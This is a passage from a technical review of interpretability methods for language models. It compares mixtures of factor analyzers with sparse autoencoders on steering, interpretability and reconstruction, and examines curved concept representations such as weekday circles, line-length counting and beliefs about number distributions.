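Written this way, an MFA is also a dictionary. With $K$ regions and $R$ local directions each, it contains $K(1+R)$ vectors, so 8,000 regions with ten directions each give 88,000 vectors, more than the 65,000 features of the Gemma SAE in the comparison. But an SAE can combine any of its features to represent an activation, while an MFA can use only one region's eleven vectors for an activation that belongs to that region.

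Shafran and colleagues trained 12 MFAs, using three sizes (about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions) for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each MFA on 100 million activations. They set the starting centres with k-means, which groups points around their nearest centre. Starting from random numbers produced a worse fit, and starting from randomly chosen activations left the centres less evenly spread. The regions therefore depend partly on the starting point, and the paper doesn't report how many of them reappear when the training is repeated.

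### A subspace without preferred axes

Training identifies each region's local subspace but not the individual directions within it. The loss depends on $W_k$ only through the covariance. If $Q$ is a rotation, then

$$(W_kQ)(W_kQ)^{T} = W_kQQ^{T}W_k^{T} = W_kW_k^{T}$$

so rotating the coordinates leaves the loss unchanged. For example, the local directions (3, 0) and (0, 1) give $WW^{T} = \mathrm{diag}(9, 1)$. A rotation by 45 degrees turns them into (2.12, 0.71) and (−2.12, 0.71), which give exactly the same matrix. Both pairs span the same plane and describe the same cloud of points.

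Independent component analysis can choose a rotation because it assumes that values along the correct axes are not normally distributed. MFA assumes that its factors are normally distributed with equal variance in every direction, so rotating them does not change how well the model fits the data. A researcher who wants specific axes therefore has to add a rule for choosing them, such as taking the directions of greatest variance within the region.

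Rotating the activation space may make an MFA fit worse, because its noise has to be independent in each coordinate. If we stretch individual coordinates instead, we can compensate exactly by stretching the MFA's centres, directions and noise, so the responsibilities stay the same. An SAE's reconstruction error, by contrast, is unchanged by rotation but not by stretching.

### From "National" to film genres

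Some regions are narrow, such as one in Llama-3.1-8B that is concentrated on the word "National". Moving an activation towards its centre makes words such as "Association", "Museum" and "Championship" more likely. Adding one of its local directions raises the probability of "League", "Football" and "Hockey", while adding another raises that of "Commission", "Committee" and "Congress". A broad region covers film and fiction genres. Moving an activation towards its centre makes "thriller", "horror" and "comedy" more likely, and its local directions separate fantasy from television series and spy stories.

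A rotated set of local directions would fit the activations equally well and might mix hockey with committees, so these examples don't establish that each direction represents a single concept. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge this and present the word lists only as qualitative evidence. The labels that GPT-5-mini gave to individual directions have the same weakness. It classed each direction as semantic, if it depends on what a text means, or syntactic, if it depends on the text's form. People found this distinction hard too, with an average agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.29. However, all three annotators agreed on which of 29 regions were broad and which were narrow.

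Adding regions makes them narrower. In Gemma, most of the added regions are for particular words, while Llama's regions remain mostly broad even at 32,000. A large theme can also span several regions, as when separate regions for happiness and surprise lie in a neighbourhood about emotions. In a sample of 670 regions, 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20 per cent with all three, according to GPT-5-mini. The paper gives no comparison figures for randomly chosen regions.

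A researcher looking for "emotion" therefore has to decide which regions to group together. SAEs create the same problem when a larger dictionary splits one feature into several. The distances between the regions' centres help with the grouping, but they change if the coordinates are stretched.

### Copying one variable

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests whether a method can copy a single variable, such as a city's continent, from one input to another. Shafran and colleagues used masking to choose which parts of the MFA representation to copy, as the benchmark does for SAE features. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Gemma-2-2B, then for Llama-3.1-8B. The last row shows distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns its directions from the labelled swaps.

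| What the method copies | Continent | Country | Language | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected parts of an MFA | 85.7 / 81.6 | 60.0 / 62.8 | 64.0 / 67.3 | 80.2 / 70.5 |
| Selected SAE features | 71.7 / 70.6 | 56.1 / 57.6 | 58.9 / 56.8 | 64.9 / 65.6 |
| Selected principal components | 70.0 / 74.0 | 53.0 / 54.0 | 56.0 / 57.0 | 77.9 / 74.3 |
| Selected raw coordinates | 69.7 / 78.1 | 65.0 / 60.4 | 58.0 / 63.1 | 82.1 / 75.0 |
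| Directions learned by DAS | 84.2 / 81.1 | 67.7 / 64.1 | 69.7 / 69.1 | 92.0 / 91.7 |

MFA scores higher than the SAE on all eight tests and higher than raw coordinates on five. Its lead over DAS on the continent task is too small to matter.

The MFA's lead over the SAE is much larger, but the two methods had different training data. The SAEs were public ones trained on general text. Instead of using the large MFAs described above, the researchers fitted new ones to the benchmark's own training examples. They tried 25 or 50 regions for the city tasks and 100 or 250 for multiple choice, and reported the best setting. A region fitted only to prompts about cities can easily end up representing one continent. An SAE trained on the same prompts would be a fairer comparison.

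Two ablations on these tasks show which parts of the MFA matter. When masking could select only centres, Gemma's scores on the city tasks hardly changed (86, 59 and 64), but its score for the answer position fell from 80 to 39. In the second ablation, a single factor analyzer, which has one centre and one set of directions, matched the full MFA on the city tasks but scored only about 35 per cent for the answer position in both models. Information about cities is therefore available either from the region or from a few directions shared by all the data, but MFA needs both its regions and its local directions for the answer position.

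Shafran and colleagues take the answer-position result as evidence that complex variables require local geometry. The principal components in the table weaken this argument. They are global directions, yet they come within about two points of MFA on Gemma and beat it on Llama. The single factor analyzer had only as many directions as one MFA region, so it may have failed because it had too few, rather than because they were global.

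### An interpretability score of 0.96

The paper's most striking number compares how much of an activation people can interpret. If a method writes the activation as a sum of vectors $v_i$, and $I$ contains the ones that count as interpretable, the score is

$$\text{IF} = \frac{\sum_{i\in I}\lVert v_i\rVert}{\sum_i\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

On 50 activations for each method, MFA averaged 0.96 and the SAEs 0.29. But an MFA has only two vectors to interpret, the centre and the local offset, while an SAE has one for every active feature. Suppose the centre has length 9 and fits the text, while the offset has length 3 and means nothing. MFA would still score 0.75. An SAE with 50 active features of equal length would need at least 38 that fit the text to match that score.

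The standards for counting a vector as interpretable also differed. For the local offset, annotators compared the activation with its ten nearest neighbours in the region and the ten most distant points. The offset passed if the activation shared a concept with the neighbours that was weak or absent in the distant points. An SAE feature passed if a language model judged its Neuronpedia description relevant to the text. These automatic descriptions can be wrong even when the feature is good, as with the feature for Italian places. A fairer test would judge SAE features by the same comparison between similar and dissimilar examples.

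The centres have another advantage in this score. Activations share a large average component, and every centre includes it, which makes the centres long. An SAE can store this average in its constant vector, which the score leaves out. A broad label such as "text about films" can therefore account for most of an activation's length while missing what distinguishes that activation from those for other text about films. The result supports the claim that an MFA gives short, readable descriptions, but not the claim that it makes activations three times as interpretable.

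### Moving towards a centre

To steer with an MFA, Shafran and colleagues move the activation part of the way to a region's centre:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha\mu_k$$

For SAE features, the difference in means and ReFT-r1 (the single-direction method from AxBench), they instead added a multiple of a vector. They randomly chose 250 regions or features per layer and had each model continue "I think that" at many steering strengths. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text matched the concept and how fluent it was. Each region or feature's score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at its best strength.

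MFA beat both the SAEs and the difference in means in most settings. On Gemma, its median score was about twice as high, and on Llama it was about a third higher, although it did worse at layer 8. These gains came from expressing the concepts more strongly, since MFA's text was usually slightly less fluent. Prompting and ReFT-r1 did better than MFA. Adding more regions did not consistently help.

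The methods also had to produce different concepts, taken from descriptions of MFA's own regions for MFA and from descriptions of SAE features for the SAEs and the difference in means. If a theme such as films is easier to elicit than a specific pattern, MFA had an easier task.

To choose a steering rule for each method, the researchers tried both rules on a separate sample of 100 regions and features at layer 18 of Gemma. The average scores were:

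| Method | Moving towards a point | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|
| MFA with 32,000 regions | 0.24 | 0.124 |
| SAE | 0.177 | 0.195 |

MFA's advantage depends on the rule. The SAE does better when both methods add a vector, but MFA leads by 0.045, or 23 per cent, when each uses its better rule. That lead is much smaller than the twofold gain in the medians, and scores within this sample varied widely, with standard deviations of about 0.2. Moving towards a point reduced the SAE's score by 0.018, which is about the size of that drop's standard error, although the paper says it reduced the score "sharply".

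Adding a region's centre to an activation works badly because it mostly lengthens the activation along the direction that all texts share. Suppose the average activation is (10, 0), the region's centre is (10, 2), and the current activation is (10, −1). Adding half the centre gives (15, 0). Moving halfway to the centre gives (10, 0.5), which changes only the coordinate that distinguishes the region. Subtracting the average from the centre before adding it would avoid the problem and turn the centre into a kind of difference in means.

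In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested steering on six concepts with many possible values, such as animals, countries and days of the week. For every method, they sampled points from its representation of the concept, moved activations towards them, and had a language model judge the text. Their score runs from 0 to 2 and combines relevance, fluency, instruction following and variety, so a method that can only produce text about lions scores poorly on animals. The table gives average scores on Gemma-3-1B.

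| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Difference in means between each pair of values, centred on the concept's average | 1.59 |
| Single factor analyzer, trained on the concept | 1.58 |
| One MFA region, trained on general text | 1.40 |
| Random points around the concept's average | 1.39 |
| Difference in means, single direction | 1.04 |
| SAE features | 0.99 |
| Prompting | 0.98 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 |

MFA again beats the SAE and the single directions, but random points around the concept's average do equally well without any learned directions, so much of the benefit comes from having a good centre. The methods centred on the concept also do worse when the researchers move their centre to the origin. The SAE and the single directions have no centre, so moving towards their points also removes part of the average activation. Using one rule for every method is therefore not neutral either.

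In the larger models, random points did much worse, which suggests that the directions matter more there, and prompting was the best method overall. MFA was also less reliable than the table suggests. For days of the week, it scored between 1.34 and 1.55 on three models but only 0.32 on Llama-3.1-8B, where the SAE scored 1.40. Choosing the region for a concept requires labelled examples, and a poor choice may explain the low score. The methods at the top of the table learned from texts about the concept itself, so they had more relevant training data than MFA.

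MFA has worked well in models that process both images and text. In *Through the LENS*, Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) trained MFAs with 8,192 regions and ten local directions on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. People rated 80 steered outputs, with median scores of 1.64 for MFA, 1.43 for prompting, 0.31 for an SAE and 0.30 for the difference in means. But only MFA moved activations towards a point. The difference in means was also computed from sentences alone, so its weakness at steering image tokens is not surprising.

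The same study includes a retrieval test that does not depend on how the model is steered. For each of 1,000 kinds of object, Kachko and colleagues took a photograph of the object and an image of its written name, then checked whether the most similar representation was the correct match. In Qwen3-VL, 14.9 per cent of the matches were correct with raw activations from layer 27, compared with 48.6 per cent with MFA responsibilities and local coordinates. In LLaVA, the MFA representation stayed below 5 per cent, so the benefit depends on the model.

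### One region at a time

An MFA assumes that each activation comes from a single region, whereas an SAE represents it as a sum of several features. Suppose a model can represent any of 30 topics in any of 20 languages. An SAE can describe all 600 combinations with 50 vectors, one for each topic and one for each language. An MFA that gives each combination its own centre needs 600 regions. Local directions can reduce this number, but only if the combinations within a region vary along few enough directions.

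*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that responsibilities do not let an MFA represent an activation as a sum of contributions from several regions. If two regions each have a responsibility of 0.5, either is equally likely to have produced the activation, and the MFA reconstructs it as their average, not their sum. For the centres (4, 0) and (0, 4), the average is (2, 2) and the sum is (4, 4). On artificial data made by adding points from several curved shapes, MFA reached an $R^2$ of only about 0.38 for the individual shapes. This confirms the argument, but because the data were built with the structure that MFA rules out, it does not show how often the argument applies to a language model.

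On real activations, the restriction to one region costs less than this result suggests. Shafran and colleagues measured the squared reconstruction error on 10 million activations from Wikipedia text:

| Model and layer | SAE | MFA, 8,000 regions | MFA, 32,000 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 0.896 | 0.800 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 4.678 | 4.477 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
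| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.051 | 0.045 |

According to the paper's text, SAEs had lower error in every setting, but the largest MFA actually had lower error in two of the four. The result for layer 8 of Llama is suspicious because replacing each activation with the nearest of only 1,000 k-means centres gave an error of 0.007, less than a third of the SAE's. The SAE may not have suited these activations, or the evaluation may have applied it incorrectly. In all settings, k-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of an MFA with the same number of regions, so the local directions capture real variation. MFA works less well on unusual text because it has to assign each activation to some region, even if none fits.

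In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun group dictionary vectors into blocks that each span a small subspace. Several blocks can be active at once, so the method can combine a subspace for language with one for topic instead of choosing only one. They report that the same principle greatly improves MFA on their artificial data. Their experiments on trained networks used image models, where most blocks had two to four effective dimensions.

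## Concepts that lie on curves: days, counts and beliefs

A mixture of factor analyzers approximates a curved cloud of activations with flat pieces. Some researchers instead try to describe the concept manifold, the curve or surface in activation space on which the values of one concept lie. The best-known example is the days of the week, whose activations form a circle in several models.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and 51.4 degrees between neighbours. Thursday is then at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). Moving three days forward means adding (−1.90, 0.43) to Monday but (1.90, 0.43) to Friday. These vectors point 154 degrees apart, so no single vector moves every day forward by three. Adding Monday's vector to Friday gives (−2.80, 0), far outside the circle. The days of the week therefore have no single concept direction,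 unlike gender.

### Circles for days and months

A representation with two coordinates may encode one two-dimensional concept or two separate concepts. Latitude and longitude, for example, could be two concepts with a direction each. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore call a representation irreducible only if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. A circle meets this definition because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values, and both coordinates are usually active.

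The researchers searched for such cases by grouping the dictionary vectors of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that pointed in similar directions, then rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. They found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. The three GPT-2 circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th for irreducibility among 1,000 groups. The researchers found few other examples that they could interpret, and don't know whether their method missed others or whether few exist.

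They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would get, so a model can have a circle without being able to do the task.

For the intervention, Engels and colleagues numbered the days from 0 to 6 and fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's name to the point

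$$(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7))$$

where $\alpha$ is the day's number. They replaced this point with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they moved the point to other distances from the centre, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. These models therefore read the day from the plane of the circle.

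*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions by ordinary addition rather than by rotating this circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The paper used distributed alignment search to find where the model holds the sum. Copying the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months often made the model answer February. Copying it from the months question into "6+8=" made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month.

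This model stores the day or month on a circle but doesn't calculate with that circle. At the last token, where the model combines the two numbers, the researchers could not reliably find the month circle until at least four layers after the addition. The addition instead uses circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, because changing the day on the circle changes one of the numbers that the model adds.

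### Steering across the circle or around it

The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), only 0.22 from the centre of the circle. Its distance from the days ranges from 0.81 for Tuesday and Wednesday to 1.22 for Saturday, so it is not much closer to any one day than to the others. If ordinary text never produces such an activation, the later layers receive an input unlike any they were trained on. Steering around the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday instead.

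The problem is much smaller for neighbouring days, because the midpoint between Monday and Tuesday is 0.90 from the centre. Both routes end at Thursday, so the choice of route matters only when steering stops partway.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared steering along a curve with steering along a straight line in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer to questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, then fitted a spline, a smooth curve through given points, to the averages in their natural order. Steering along the curve moved probability from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. On the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and around the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability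 than any single day.

This result follows partly from how the comparison is set up, because the curve goes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday and so should produce those answers along the way. A path of straight segments through the same averages would do so too, and comparing the two would show whether the curvature itself helps.

The researchers also fitted a curve to the model's output probabilities and compared distances along it with distances between activations. The table gives the correlations.

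| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The first column is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the activations for the 26 letters were at right angles to one another, with no meaningful curve, and the model always gave the correct letter with near certainty. The length of a path through the letters in alphabetical order would still increase by about the same amount at every step in each space, so the correlation would be close to 1.

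Layer 28 is also near the end of this 32-layer model, where changes in the activation translate fairly directly into changes in the output. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered the same model at layer 2. The output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. They also measured how strongly a small change at layer 2 affected layer 28. The effect was weakest at the seven days, and these regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from each day like spokes. Earlier work had found that ordinary activations tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity. The tokens for the days caused part of the pattern, but a weaker version remained when the researchers excluded those tokens from the output.

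If the arcs between neighbouring days on the circle have a meaning, some kind of text should produce activations there. Engels and colleagues suggested time of day, because "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. They also prompted the model for the hour a train leaves. Steering halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most, while an equally large step outside the plane of the circle made it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

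In prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the activation towards the centre along one day's spoke, so these prompts didn't fill the arcs either. The researchers also tested ordinary text, using tens of thousands of web excerpts that ended in a day. They made seven versions of each excerpt, one for each day. After they subtracted the average activation of each excerpt's seven versions, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

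For weekdays, the evidence favours seven separate states arranged in a circle rather than a continuous ring. But a week has only seven values, so weekdays may be the concept least likely to lie on a continuous curve. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

### Counting the characters in a line

A better candidate is the number of characters in a line of text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, although the model receives only tokens and can't see the layout. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and "tin" makes 46, which fits, but a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model has to start a new line.

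The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions contained 95 per cent of the variance among these averages, which formed a twisting curve in those dimensions. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. In the aluminum example, replacing the average for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line, even when the researchers limited the replacement to the six dimensions.

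Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would take up too many dimensions, while placing all the counts on a straight line would not keep nearby ones distinct enough. A curve through a few dimensions gives the model more room to separate nearby counts.

The curve also helps an attention head to compare two counts by their dot product. If the count $c$ and the line width $w$ were both points on one line, their dot product would be proportional to $cw$, which doesn't pick out any particular difference between them. On a circle, the model could place them at the angles $\theta c$ and $\theta w$. If the head first rotates the count by $\theta r$, the dot product is

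$$\cos(\theta(w-c-r))$$

which is largest when $r$ characters remain (or after a full turn of the circle). The real curve is more complicated, but the researchers found heads that rotate one counting curve relative to another in this way. Several heads use different offsets, which together give a precise estimate of the space left.

In the last step, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a linear boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. In the example, 8 characters remain, so "tin" fits because it needs 4 including the space before it, while "aluminum" needs 9 and doesn't fit.

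This is better evidence for a useful curve than the weekday experiments provide, because the rotation depends on the curve's shape and the researchers traced its result through to the output. But it covers only one task in one model.

### Beliefs about a list of numbers

The mean of a probability distribution can take any value, so it avoids the problem with weekdays. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The researchers call this prediction the model's belief about the mean and spread.

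The activations followed one curve when the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and another, roughly perpendicular curve when the standard deviation varied from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. Adding the shift for a new mean to the shift for a new standard deviation doesn't give the right activation for both together.

In the steering test, the researchers started from lists with a mean of 300 and tried to move the model's prediction to a mean of 500 without changing its spread. For straight steering, they added half the difference between the mean activations for 300 and 700. For curved steering, they followed a spline fitted to the activations for the means in between. Both methods could produce a mean of 500, but straight steering made the distribution much too wide, while the spline kept it close to the intended width. However, the spline had the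 advantage of being fitted to examples with intermediate means, which straight steering did not use.

It isn't obvious that the straight path should fail here. Averaging two final activations averages the score of every token. For a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the score of the number $y$ is $-(y-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, and the average for means of 300 and 700 is

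$$-\frac{(y-300)^2+(y-700)^2}{4\sigma^2} = -\frac{(y-500)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

This is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the original width. The model also rescales its final activation before computing the scores, but that could only make the result narrower. If the model's predictions had been exactly normal, straight steering would therefore have preserved or reduced their width. The widening probably occurs because the predictions deviate from a normal distribution, for example in the probabilities of numbers far from the mean. It is a property of this model, and avoiding it does not in principle require a curved path.

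A linear probe that chose among nine means from 300 to 700 was 87 per cent accurate at the first layer and 99 per cent at the last. But a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 worked less well on pairs of higher means, so the best direction for reading the mean changes along the curve. Steering along a single probe direction also changed the spread. Gradually changing the direction by interpolating between the probes preserved the spread only for means between about 300 and 500.

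A researcher who independently repeated the study found the same curves and the same difference between straight and curved steering. However, when the probe for an intermediate mean was predicted from its neighbours, it was much less similar to the trained probe than Sarfati and colleagues had reported, even when the researcher used their code. The original study had also found that the probes spread over more dimensions with each layer until the last, where they spread over fewer. That final drop disappeared when the researcher trained the probes with a different optimizer, so it is at least partly due to the training method.

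These experiments all use numbers, whose mean and spread are easy to vary. Sarfati and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to find equally clear scales for beliefs expressed in ordinary language.

### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

Each dictionary vector in an SAE is a straight direction, but a group of them can represent a curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes three ways this can happen, and Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* explains them in plain language. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, also worked on the studies by Wurgaft and colleagues, Feucht and colleagues, and Sarfati and colleagues. Much of the evidence on curves therefore comes from one group.

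In compact capture, a small fixed group of features acts as a coordinate system. For the weekday circle, two features with dictionary vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough if the SAE's constant vector is (−1, −1). A day at angle $\theta$ then has strengths $1+\cos\theta$ and $1+\sin\theta$, so Monday, at angle 0, has strengths 2 and 1. Neither feature stands for a particular day. In shattering, each feature covers its own part of the curve, such as a single day. In dilution, many features cover overlapping parts, and several are active at once.

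In this example, a penalty on the strengths makes the SAE likely to shatter the circle into one feature per day, even though two coordinate features could describe all of it. With one feature per day, the strengths add up to 1 for every activation, while with the two coordinate features they add up to 2 on average.

The researchers first tested SAEs on artificial data made from eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, spirals and Möbius strips, with six versions of each. Each data point was the sum of points from a few of these shapes in a 128-dimensional space. TopK SAEs with 512 features captured the shapes best when about four features were active per data point. They shattered the shapes when fewer features were active and diluted them when more were.

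The researchers trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, with 64 to 256 active features, and kept those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. For each concept, they added features one at a time and measured how much of the curve the group could rebuild. Every useful group had many more features than the number of dimensions the curve needed, which the paper classifies as dilution. For the concept of years, some features responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. For temperature, one feature's label was about cold weather and another's was about extreme heat. Such labels can be accurate without indicating that the two features belong to the same scale.

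To recover these scales without labels, the researchers looked for groups of features whose activity was related. They used the Ising model from physics, which assigns a probability to each pattern of active and inactive features:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. $h_i$ accounts for how often the feature is active overall, and $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly two features tend to be active together or separately, given the other features. $J_{ij}$ is positive for two features that jointly capture a curve and negative for two features that represent different days, because those are never active together. Either a positive or a negative $J_{ij}$ suggests that the two features belong to the same group.

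In a small test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, the Ising method separated the concepts clearly, but the cosine between dictionary vectors did not. This gives reason for caution about the grouping method of Engels and colleagues, which uses that cosine, although it did find the weekday circle. When applied to a whole SAE, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as an unfamiliar one for the degree of measurement error in scientific texts. The researchers still call such grouping a workaround, because features that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

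They also suggest that curves explain why SAEs trained with different seeds find different features, because many sets of features can cover the same curve. Gerasimov and colleagues found similar subspaces for unstable features, which fits this explanation. However, most of those features responded to superficial patterns, so curves are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Are curves an exception to linearity?

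Weekdays have no single direction, but defenders of linear methods can reply that the circle still lies in a plane, and a plane is a linear subspace. Engels and colleagues agree, and propose a wider version of the linear representation hypothesis in which an activation is the sum

$$h = \sum_i V_i f_i$$

where $f_i$ is a short list of numbers for concept $i$ and the columns of the matrix $V_i$ span its subspace. An ordinary concept direction is the case with one column. The subspaces of different concepts have to be nearly perpendicular, as single directions do in superposition.

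Linear probes can also read values from a curve. On the weekday circle, the dot product with Tuesday's vector is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and less for the other days, so a linear probe with a threshold of 0.8 identifies Tuesday. For line length, a linear probe explained 98.5 per cent of the variance in the count, even though the counts lie on a twisting curve. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, a successful probe therefore doesn't show that a concept occupies a single line.

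The wider hypothesis is harder to refute because any seven points fit in a six-dimensional subspace. Saying that the days lie in a linear subspace therefore means little unless the subspace is small. Two dimensions for seven days, or six for 150 counts, is a real restriction. Without a limit on the dimension, Lee and colleagues' objection to the weak version of the hypothesis applies here too. Their survey also lists a case that even a small subspace might not explain. A recurrent network, an older kind of language model, encodes a token's position in concentric layers, so the position depends on distance from the centre, not direction.

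The remaining disagreement is about whether the shape of the curve matters once we know its subspace. If the shape matters, points along the curve should correspond to intermediate values, and later layers should respond to them accordingly. Otherwise, steering along straight segments between known values should work as well as steering along a smooth curve, and the points between those values need not correspond to any value. Changing coordinates can't settle this, because stretching the space can turn a circle into an ellipse but not into a line.

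A fair test would use a continuous concept and leave out some of its values when fitting. For the lists of numbers, researchers could fit a spline to the activations for means of 300, 400, 500, 600 and 700, and connect the same points with straight segments. They could then check which path comes closer to the real activations for the omitted means of 350 and 450, and which steers better towards those means from an early layer.
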